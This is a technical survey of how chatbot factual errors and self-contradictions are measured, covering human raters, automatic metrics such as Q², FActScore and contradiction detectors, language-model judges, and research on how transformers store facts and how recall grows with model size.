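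Raters with medical training also miss errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied answers from three chatbots to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked errors. A language model also searched for errors, and the researchers sent most of the disputed sections to new reviewers, either medical experts or people with fact-checking skills. Judged against the final labels, a first reader caught only about a fifth of the sections with errors (21% when the experts ruled on the disputed sections, 20% when the fact-checkers did).

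That figure could be too low because the reviewers saw only flagged sections, so the total omits errors in the others. It could also be too high because the reviewers read the comments on each section, which may have swayed them, and some counted faults, such as missing information, that the first readers had not been told to mark. Overall ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

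A majority vote like the one behind PLATO-XL's scores makes missed errors more common if each rater misses most of them. Suppose each of three raters independently catches an error with probability s. At least two of them catch it with probability

s²(3 − 2s)

If each rater catches 80% of errors, a majority vote of three catches 90%. If each catches 21%, the vote catches only 11%. Researchers use the vote because it also removes false alarms, but a low count from three hurried raters is weak evidence that few errors exist. PLATO-XL's raters may have done much better than 21%, because chat replies are short and the errors in them are often obvious. If they missed the same proportion of errors for every model, the ratios between models would still be right, but the absolute rates would be too low.

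Some evidence also favours crowdworkers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of how crowds judge misinformation, found that non-experts often agreed with professional fact-checkers about public statements. The workers searched for evidence and wrote justifications, and pooling their judgments improved the results. Their task was easier than rating a chatbot's answer in one respect, because they were given a claim to check, whereas a chatbot's rater must first notice which phrases in the answer are claims.

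### Do raters agree with each other?

Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. In its general form, used by Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, it is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when errors are rare. The first readers in Cecil and Freedman's study marked an error about 10% of the time. Two people who did that at random would agree on about 82% of sections, mostly because both would mark nothing. The readers agreed on about 85%, so their alpha was only 0.15.

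Bao and colleagues report no agreement figure for PLATO-XL's ratings. For PLATO-K they report a respectable average kappa of 0.653, but this covers all the scores, so agreement on factual accuracy could have been lower. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three annotators with experience of language models marked hallucinations in real users' conversations and reached a kappa of 0.591.

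Specialists disagree as well. In the medical study, two experts who reviewed the same section agreed 81% of the time, two fact-checkers 67%, and an expert and a fact-checker 73%. In 12% of their judgments, experts said they would need more research to decide.

Some disagreement comes from how raters define the categories, so their labels can differ without anyone making a mistake about the facts. The *VISTA* annotators' final labels differed from those in four existing dialogue datasets in 26.4% of turns. In most of these cases, the annotators judged a turn unverifiable where the dataset's labels treated it as verifiable.

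### Self-chat, live chat and comparisons

The kind of conversation also affects the measured error rate. In a self-chat, no person asks the follow-up question that would expose a contradiction, and an odd remark by the model becomes context for the next turn. The PanGu-Bot models hallucinated about three times as often in self-chat as in conversations with people. Absolute error rates from self-chats therefore poorly predict the rates users would see.

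Rankings may be more stable than scores. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared the 2.7-billion-parameter Blender with three close relatives: one with 90 million parameters, one without fine-tuning, and one allowed to give short replies. Raters read pairs of conversations and chose the speaker they preferred, the one who sounded more human, or the one who was more interesting. They judged both self-chats, in which a model talks to itself, and chats between a person and a model. Blender won all nine comparisons with each kind of chat, although its share of the votes shifted by up to 12 percentage points between them.

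The researchers also had people chat with a bot and choose between two models' replies at every turn, or rate one model at a time, either after each reply or at the end. No method was the most sensitive for every pair of models, as these shares of preference for the 2.7-billion-parameter Blender illustrate.

| Method | Against Blender without fine-tuning | Against the 90-million-parameter Blender |
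|---|---|---|
| Choosing between replies during a chat | 93% | 49% |
| Comparing whole chats with people | 70% | 56% |
| Comparing whole self-chats | 66% | 55% |
| Rating each reply of one model | 64% | 59% |
| Rating one model after the chat | 71% | 60% |

When raters chose between models reply by reply, they could tell that the model without fine-tuning was worse, because its answers often made little sense in context. They showed no preference, however, for the larger model over one with a thirtieth of its parameters. Rating one model at a time distinguished those two slightly better, but the scores varied so much from day to day that Smith and colleagues collected ratings for all four models simultaneously. PLATO-XL's scores also come from rating one model at a time, and Bao and colleagues do not report whether the crowdworkers rated the models it was compared with in the same period.

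None of these raters counted factual errors or contradictions, so the study is only indirect evidence about either. A method that reliably detects which bot people prefer could still fail to detect which one makes more errors.

### Labels for specific errors

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested error labels directly. Its method, ABC-Eval, has annotators answer yes or no about particular behaviours in every chatbot reply, such as "contradicts something it said earlier" or "gets an encyclopedic fact wrong". It labels contradicting the user separately from self-contradiction, whereas PLATO-XL's inconsistency score combines the two. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots. Each conversation was about 30 turns long, three times the length of PLATO-XL's self-chats.

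The researchers then counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each measure could tell apart at the usual 5% significance level, using equal numbers of conversations. The label for factual errors separated all six pairs, and the label for self-contradiction separated five. Consistency ratings from 1 to 5 separated two pairs, whether annotators rated each reply or the whole conversation. Asking which of two conversations was more consistent separated only one. Four chatbots make this a small test, but it supports the yes-or-no format that Bao and colleagues chose for PLATO-XL, where the problem was what the rules told raters to count.

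In a first trial, with four to nine labels per task, agreement between annotators was only 0.18. The researchers then split the work into smaller tasks with at most four labels each, and agreement among graduate-level annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50. They also added training conversations with known answers and admitted only annotators who made few mistakes on the last one. They paid annotators $1.96 per conversation for the task on factual knowledge and $0.87 for the one on contradictions and repetition.

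The conversations also show how the two denominators differ. Blender2, a successor to Blender that ran without its internet search in this study, used facts correctly in about 20% of its replies and incorrectly in fewer than 1%. Counted only over the replies that used facts, its error rate could have been close to 5%.

Finch and colleagues also asked which behaviours predicted how highly the students rated a conversation. Self-contradictions helped predict the ratings, but factual errors did not, perhaps because the students did not notice them or did not mind. Engagingness scores, on which PLATO-XL did very well, may therefore reflect a chatbot's consistency to some extent but its factual accuracy very little.

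## How well do automatic metrics detect these errors?

Raters found too few contradictions in PLATO-XL's self-chats to support firm conclusions. A program that detected errors reliably could check many thousands of replies and settle comparisons between models. Many existing detectors rank models by error rate fairly well but are much less reliable at deciding whether a particular reply is wrong.

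### Word overlap and perplexity

The simplest automatic scores count the words a reply shares with a trusted text. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, collected replies from two dialogue models that work from a sentence in Wikipedia. One source sentence was "During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine." The model replied, "in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine", which is the wrong way round. Nine of its ten words also appear in the source. A common overlap score, F1, is

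F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the source)

The false reply scores 2 × 9 / (10 + 11), or 86%. A true reply in different words, such as "Yes, French cooks learned much from Italy back then", shares only the word "French" and scores 10%.

BLEU, which scores replies by matching runs of words, can also mislead when used to compare models. MemNet's replies that conflicted with the source scored 7.5, higher than the 5.1 for dodecaDialogue's replies that agreed with it.

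Perplexity does not look at a model's own replies at all. It measures how well the model predicts the T tokens of a reply that a person wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p for each token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model can have low perplexity on human text and still make false statements when it generates its own. Perplexity scores are also not comparable between models that divide text into different tokens.

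Perplexity may still fall as models become more accurate. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) had researchers in their lab mark hallucinations in replies from nine models, eight of which looked up Wikipedia passages before replying. The correlation between perplexity and hallucination was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. But the model without lookup hallucinated in 68% of its replies and the others in 8% to 22%, which gives that one model a large influence on the correlation. Among the seven lookup models with reported perplexities, the correlation is only about 0.4. When one of these models read 25 passages instead of 5, its perplexity improved from 12.7 to 12.1, but its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%.

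### Comparing replies with a reference text

Shuster and colleagues proposed Knowledge F1 as a better measure than ordinary F1, which compares a model's reply with the reply a person gave at the same point in the conversation. Knowledge F1 uses the same formula but compares the model's reply with the passage that the person consulted. The 86% for the false statement about cuisine is therefore a Knowledge F1 score, and the metric fails on that reply.

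The metric does much better when comparing whole models. Across the nine models, its correlation with hallucination was −0.95 (higher scores went with fewer hallucinations), compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. Among the seven lookup models, it is still about −0.9. A model that uses the right passage will usually repeat more of its words, and exact reversals like the one about cuisine are presumably too rare to affect the average much.

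Knowledge F1 scores are hard to interpret on their own, however. People's replies scored 36% on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker could consult the encyclopedia. On a similar set about films, people's replies scored only 5%, lower than those of a model that looked nothing up. The metric also gives no credit for a true fact that the person did not use. It can't be applied to PLATO-XL's self-chats, because there is no record of a passage that a person consulted.

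Honovich and colleagues designed Q² to compare facts instead of words. It works in four steps:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in a reply, and a language model writes a question that each one answers.
2. Another model answers each question from the reply itself. The program drops the question if the answer differs from the marked phrase, or if the question concerns "I" or "you" and so probably asks about an opinion.
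3. The same model answers the remaining questions from the source text.
4. The program compares the two answers. A question scores 1 if they match or the reply's answer follows from the source's, and 0 if they conflict or the source has no answer. Unclear cases get a word-overlap score. The average over all questions is the reply's score.

In one conversation, a model replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." Its source described purple as a colour between blue and red, so the reply was accurate. The Q² metric produced two valid questions, including "What is purple?" The answer taken from the reply was "my favorite color", which the source did not support. If that question scores 0 and the other scores 1, the reply gets 0.5. Honovich and colleagues counted any reply at 0.5 or below as inconsistent, so this reply would fail because of a harmless opinion.

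Researchers tested the Q² metric on 600 replies, half of which three of the researchers had labelled as inconsistent with the source and half as consistent. It classified 77.3% of the replies correctly. It caught 87% of the inconsistent replies but also flagged 32% of the consistent ones. The test was hard because the researchers had deliberately chosen inconsistent replies that read well.

The Q² study also simulated chatbots by drawing replies from the same collection, with 5% to 25% of each chatbot's replies inconsistent. Q²'s rankings of these chatbots had an average correlation of 0.98 with the human labels, compared with 0.88 for word overlap and 0.31 for BLEU. Real models would be harder to rank because they also differ in style and in how often they give opinions, while the simulated chatbots differed only in their share of inconsistent replies.

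### Checking one claim at a time

Q² needs a source text, and a chatbot that replies from its parameters has none. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore check claims against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, whether or not the model used it. They split a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculate

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

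Suppose a chatbot describes Thierry Henry as a French former footballer who was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. This description makes four claims, the last two of which were made by a model that Shuster and colleagues tested. The first two are true, but Henry was born in 1977 and did not play for England, so the score is 50%, a partial credit that labels for whole replies cannot give.

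The score depends on how the text is split. Someone who treats "French former footballer" as a single fact would get one in three instead of two in four. Every fact also counts equally, so a model can raise its score by adding trivial but true facts.

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies and paid freelancers to check each fact against Wikipedia. Where two freelancers checked the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. The checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automatic version. A language model splits the text into facts, a search program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model decides whether they support each fact. Its estimates of a system's overall score had an error of less than 2%. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score, so the labels for individual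 facts may be less accurate than this suggests.

The score leaves out requests that a model declines. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. But ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, while InstructGPT declined only 0.5%. If every refusal counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink by about half.

An unsupported fact is not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Thirteen contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia, and seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true. Five were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

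*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, states the same assumptions, including that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Biographies mostly meet this condition, but small talk often does not. PLATO-XL's chit-chat, for example, contained almost no checkable facts. A claim checker would first have to separate facts from opinions and invented personal details. Error rates measured on biographies may also overestimate those in chat, because Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of each text, and chat replies are typically only a sentence or two long.

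### Detecting contradictions between utterances

To find a self-contradiction, a program can check a model's reply against the earlier conversation. Most detectors use natural language inference, which classifies a pair of statements as an entailment if the second follows from the first, a contradiction if they cannot both be true, and neutral otherwise. Dialogue NLI, a dataset for training such detectors, also treats "I'm a manager" and "I'm a doctor" as a contradiction, although one person could be both.

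*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson et al., 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset for training detectors on more realistic examples. Crowdworkers continued existing conversations so that the last utterance contradicted something the same speaker had said. They wrote 17,713 such conversations, and other workers verified the 4,121 of these set aside for development and testing. The dataset also includes an equal number of ordinary conversations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

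They compared two ways of using the same language model. One detector read the whole conversation at once. The other compared the last utterance, uₙ, with each earlier utterance uᵢ by the same speaker and kept the highest probability of a contradiction:

score = max over i of f(uᵢ, uₙ)

| Test | Whole conversation | Pairs of utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
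| Contradictions by chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Conversations with the contradicted statement removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The last row explains why the first detector did so well on human writing but so badly on chatbots. Nie and colleagues removed the contradiction from each conversation by deleting the earlier statement that the last utterance contradicted. The detector still reported a contradiction in about two-thirds of the conversations, apparently because it had learned to recognise how people phrase deliberate contradictions. The pairwise detector made the same mistake in one in five conversations.

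A detector with 84.7% accuracy on a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms in real chats, where contradictions are much rarer. In the full conversations that Nie and colleagues collected between people and chatbots, 381 of the bots' utterances were contradictions. This number is probably higher than normal, because some workers had been goading the bots. The pairwise detector caught 283 of the contradictions but also raised about 900 false alarms, so only 24% of its warnings were correct.

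These figures imply a false-alarm rate of at least 10%. In 250 replies with six contradictions, the number raters found for PLATO-XL in English, such a detector would catch four or five and wrongly flag about 25 other replies. The detector was more useful for comparing bots, since its average score for each bot had a correlation of 0.81 with the contradiction rate that people found.

That agreement can break down if developers use the detector to improve a model. Nie and colleagues had Blender generate several candidate replies by sampling and used the detector to choose among them. The share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human judges found contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Choosing replies this way did reduce contradictions, but mostly it selected replies whose contradictions the detector missed.

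### Missing questions and ambiguous replies

Comparing pairs of utterances fails when a reply depends on the question before it. The pairwise detector does not receive the user's questions, so it would miss the contradiction in Zheng and colleagues' example of a chatbot that says it both likes and dislikes cats. Without the questions, the answers "Dogs, cats" and "cats" do not conflict. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle reasoning between speakers, such as working out that a pronoun refers to something the other person mentioned.

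Joining each reply to its question would help a detector in simple cases, such as finding the conflict between "Which animals do you like? Dogs, cats" and "Which animals do you dislike? Cats". Q² does something similar when it compares answers. But in DECODE, the detector that was given the whole conversation, including the users' questions, did worse on chatbots than the one that wasn't.

Chatbots also contradict themselves in ways that people rarely do when writing contradictions on purpose. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, gathered about 10,500 contradictory replies from eight models, including PLATO-XL, and read 50 from each. For seven of the models, at least four of the 50 replies also had a conflict within the reply, such as a speaker saying they had been to a place before but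 had never visited the country it is in. The researchers found no such conflict in 200 contradictions that people had written for DECODE. A detector trained on human-written contradictions had limited accuracy on the models' replies, and training on the new collection improved it.

People also found these replies harder to judge. When at least one of three workers marked a human-written reply as contradictory, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time. For the models' replies, they agreed only 30.4% of the time. This disagreement limits how closely any detector can match human judgments. In one example, a speaker has just had a promising interview. PLATO-2, continuing as that speaker, says it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction if both mentions refer to the same interview, but not if the second is a follow-up.

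### Sampling several answers

Some methods for detecting hallucinations need no reference text. They rest on the idea that a model which knows a fact will give the same answer each time, while a model that is guessing will vary. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates several more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. Semantic entropy measures the variation directly. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, often with an inference model that puts two answers together if each entails the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

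H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose we ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia ten times. If it answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times, H is 0.67, which suggests it may be guessing. If it answers Sydney all ten times, H is 0, the same as if it had always answered Canberra. The formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. A model could easily learn such an error from a common misconception in its training text.

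Metrics that detect hallucinations by checking whether a model's answers agree can seriously distort comparisons between models of different sizes. If a larger model repeats one wrong answer where a smaller one varies between several, the larger model will appear to hallucinate less even though it is wrong just as often.

Sampled replies can also differ in ways unrelated to facts about the world. PLATO's candidate replies about the Appalachians, for example, disagreed about the speaker's invented past. Sampling can show that a model is likely to contradict itself on such a subject, but finding an actual contradiction still requires comparing a reply with what the model said earlier.

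### Language models as judges

Developers now often use general language models as judges to find faults in conversations. *RankJudge* tests 21 of these judges, including the leading models of spring 2026. It uses pairs of conversations that GPT-5.5 wrote about the same research paper, medical abstract or company filing, with one flaw planted in one turn of one conversation. The flaws are of seven kinds, including self-contradiction and fabricated answers. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw.

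The results place judges and conversation pairs on one scale, much like chess ratings. A judge with rating R succeeds on a pair of difficulty D with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

The median difficulty was 849 for fabricated answers and 1525 for missed clarifications, where the assistant guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking. The formula then gives these success rates on a pair of median difficulty:

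| Judge | Rating | Fabricated answer | Missed clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | over 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | over 99% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 94% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 762 | 38% | 1% |

Most judges detected fabrications easily, partly because they could compare each answer with the source document. In open-ended chat, they would have to find the evidence or rely on their own knowledge, so detection rates would probably be lower.

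Planted self-contradictions were harder to detect reliably than fabricated answers. At least one judge was right and at least one was wrong on 94 of 96 self-contradiction pairs, compared with 104 of 156 pairs for fabricated answers. Weaker judges often classed contradictions as evasion, meaning an answer that avoids the point. They may have noticed that something was wrong, but their counts of contradictions would be too low. Claude Opus 4.7 still did worse than the older Opus 4.6 after researchers tried four revised prompts, including one that told it to prefer self-contradiction over evasion whenever a claim conflicted with an earlier turn.

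Some of the judges' apparent errors may be due to faults in the test. The researchers checked 120 pairs and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label. They removed these and the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, where such faults were most common.

Judges did better on conversations they had written themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 11th place to 3rd when it replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. Models may more easily recognise the kind of flaw they would plant. This is more likely than the researchers' explanation, self-preference, because the same model writes both conversations in a pair, so a judge cannot gain by favouring its own style. Having one writer per pair also means the test cannot show whether judges favour replies from larger models.

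Larger judge models are not necessarily better. Ratings rose with size among three Qwen3.5 models, from 1373 at 35 billion parameters to 1571 at 397 billion. But Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 1695.

Most of these results come from side-by-side comparisons, whereas PLATO-XL's raters scored one model at a time. When the judges rated single conversations from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound ones over 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than 1 point.

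## How do parameters hold facts, and how does recall grow with size?

The first half of the PLATO-XL claim depends on parametric knowledge, meaning facts that a model can produce from its parameters alone. Bao and colleagues cited a Google experiment for the idea that larger models hold more of this knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) asked models of several sizes factual questions without giving them any text to find the answers in.

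### Answering questions from memory

The models belonged to Google's T5 family, which learned mainly by filling in gaps in web text. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned each model on questions with short answers, then tested it on questions it had not seen. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain queries that people typed into search engines, and TriviaQA contains questions from quiz leagues.

| Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
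|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9% | 27.9% | 29.1% |
| 770 million | 28.5% | 30.6% | 35.9% |
| 3 billion | 30.4% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| 11 billion | 32.6% | 37.2% | 50.1% |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8% | 40.8% | 60.5% |

The largest model has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. It scored 21 points higher on the quiz questions in TriviaQA, but less than 7 points higher on Natural Questions. For the last row, the researchers continued training on Wikipedia sentences in which they had hidden a name or a date. Without adding parameters, this raised the TriviaQA score by 10 points, more than the increase from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters had.

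The scores are probably too low, because the scoring program accepted only answers that closely matched a listed one. The researchers read 150 answers that the program had marked wrong on Natural Questions. Forty were acceptable, and another 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without more context. After correcting for this, they estimated the best model's accuracy at 57.8%.

The T5 result may not carry over to PLATO-XL, even though T5's largest version also has 11 billion parameters. The experiment tests recall with questions that each call for one short fact, whereas in a chat the model largely determines which facts come up. T5 was also trained on web pages, and PLATO-XL on social media.

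### Where a fact is stored

T5 and PLATO-XL are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of the parameters.

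Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these parts work like a memory. If x is the vector that comes in, the output is

FF(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)

Each kᵢ is a key, a vector of parameters that the layer compares with x. A closer match makes mᵢ larger, so the layer adds more of the corresponding value vᵢ to its output. The value makes some next tokens more probable and others less.

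To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random and collected the 25 texts that activated each key most. Graduate students found a recurring pattern in the texts for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to particular words, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to subjects, such as television shows. Some values favoured the token that usually came next in the texts that activated their keys. One favoured "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that most activated its key, such as one ending in "in large".

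These examples are habits of phrasing more than facts about the world. A single memory also seldom decides the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. A fact such as Canberra being Australia's capital is therefore probably spread over many memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this picture, but presents the idea that feed-forward layers store knowledge as only one interpretation.

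Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced particular facts through a network. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all the internal vectors.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
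3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one of the original vectors, at a chosen token and layer.

If "Seattle" becomes more probable again in the third run, the restored vector carried information about the answer. The size of the effect is

p(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention in later layers then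 copies the information to where it is used.

They tested this by editing facts. In one feed-forward layer, they found the key for the Space Needle and changed the parameters so that this key returned a value leading to "Paris", while disturbing other keys as little as possible. On a set of 10,000 facts, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit does not show where a fact was stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Edits worked well at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, so an edit can evidently override a fact from a layer that did not hold it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding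 the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits may also change less than they appear to. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the same editing method reliably changed the answer to the edited sentence, but did much worse when the test reversed the statement or used a synonym. A model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" may therefore not apply that change in other contexts.

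Training experiments avoid the problem with edits and also point to the feed-forward parameters. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. The model learned 1% of the new facts when they updated only the attention parameters and 94% when they updated only the feed-forward parameters, almost the same as when they updated everything.

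Attention can store facts too. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models from scratch without any feed-forward parts, and these stored about as much per parameter as ordinary models if they saw each fact often enough. Facts usually seem to end up in the feed-forward parts, but they don't have to. For the PLATO-XL claim, total capacity matters more than where the facts are stored.

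### How much knowledge fits

Measuring a model's capacity requires knowing exactly how much information its training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore wrote short biographies of invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose these details at random, so a model had to store them rather than infer them.

They measured information in bits. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a university from a list of 300 takes about 8.2 bits. The details of one person come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The researchers worked out from the model's predictions how many bits it must have stored, and divided by the number of parameters:

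capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / parameters

Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached a ratio of about 2 when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varying words. None exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the ratio fell to about 1.

If 2 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, a model of PLATO-XL's size could store at most

11 billion × 2 = 22 billion bits = 2.75 gigabytes

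That would be enough to store the details of about 460 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits would already cover the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

PLATO-XL cannot have come close to this limit, because its training supplied far less knowledge than a model of its size could store. A biography is about 70 tokens, so presenting 460 million biographies 1,000 times each would take roughly 30 trillion tokens. PLATO-XL processed 150 billion, about one two-hundredth of that, and most of what people write on social media is not encyclopedic fact.

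The figure of 2 bits also depends on the kind of data a model stores. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would be almost 5 gigabytes for 11 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, or about 1.1 gigabytes. Of the three kinds of data, the biographies are closest to the knowledge a chatbot needs because they contain facts. All three estimates come from models much smaller than PLATO-XL.

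### Why models lose rare facts first

Part of the reason lies in the training objective, which is an average over all the text. Storing a fact helps the model predict a token only when that fact comes up. The benefit for the average is therefore roughly

frequency of the fact × improvement each time it comes up

When a model's capacity or training time is limited, training reduces the average loss most by storing common facts and leaving out rare ones. Rare facts also lead to fewer parameter updates, separated by long stretches of unrelated text.

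Unrelated text in the training data can greatly reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven junk tokens with each token of their biographies, and still presented each biography 100 times, that capacity fell by a factor of 20. For 11 billion parameters, that would leave about 70 megabytes of the 2.75 gigabytes. With 1,000 presentations, the same mixture reduced capacity by only a factor of 1.3, so junk mainly pushes out facts that appear less often in training. Adding a marker at the start of every useful text reduced the loss at 100 presentations from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

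Real models show the same pattern. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions in seven groups, from widely known to very obscure. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The gain was 7 points for the easiest questions, which most models could already answer, 30 for the middle group, and only 2 for the most obscure, which hardly any models could answer.

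Part of this result follows from how Li built the test. He sorted the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions that larger models do better on. But size also explained 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions made by others, though Li had scores for only ten open models.

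Li found no clear sign that newer models know more than older ones of the same size. After he accounted for size, scores rose by about 0.1 points per month, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test that relies more on scientific reasoning, the increase was about 2 points per month. Developers have learned to get much better reasoning out of a given number of parameters, but apparently not many more stored facts. The link between size and recall that Roberts and colleagues found in 2020 therefore also holds for newer models.

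Recall depends on how often the particular fact appears in the training data, not how often its subject does. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's test, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. People often mention a famous bridge but rarely say when it opened, so a chatbot can talk fluently about a well-known subject and still get its dates wrong.

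### Predicting recall from size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The OpenAlex catalogue lists 8.6 million works on the largest topic, energy, and 32 on the smallest, preventing school dropout in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references, and an automated service, SourceVerify, searched for each one.

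The service compared five details of each reference with the records it found. A match counted +1, a contradiction −1 and an unconfirmed detail 0, with partial credit for near matches. The score is a weighted average of these, with negative results set to zero. If a reference has the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and gives no identifier, its score is

(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.60

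Smith and colleagues multiplied this by a second score for relevance to the topic, which a language model assigned. They called the product quality.

The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, so he has a financial interest in it. His four co-authors rated 288 references to check the service. Its results matched their ratings 94.4% of the time, and every mismatch was a real paper that it had failed to confirm, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too low.

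The researchers fitted their formula to 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, all of them dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. With P for the number of parameters in billions and S for the number of catalogued works on the topic, the fitted formula is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs steeply and levels off near 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Within individual model families, the researchers report that the formula explains 74% to 94%, but each family has only three to six models, and a curve can easily fit so few points.

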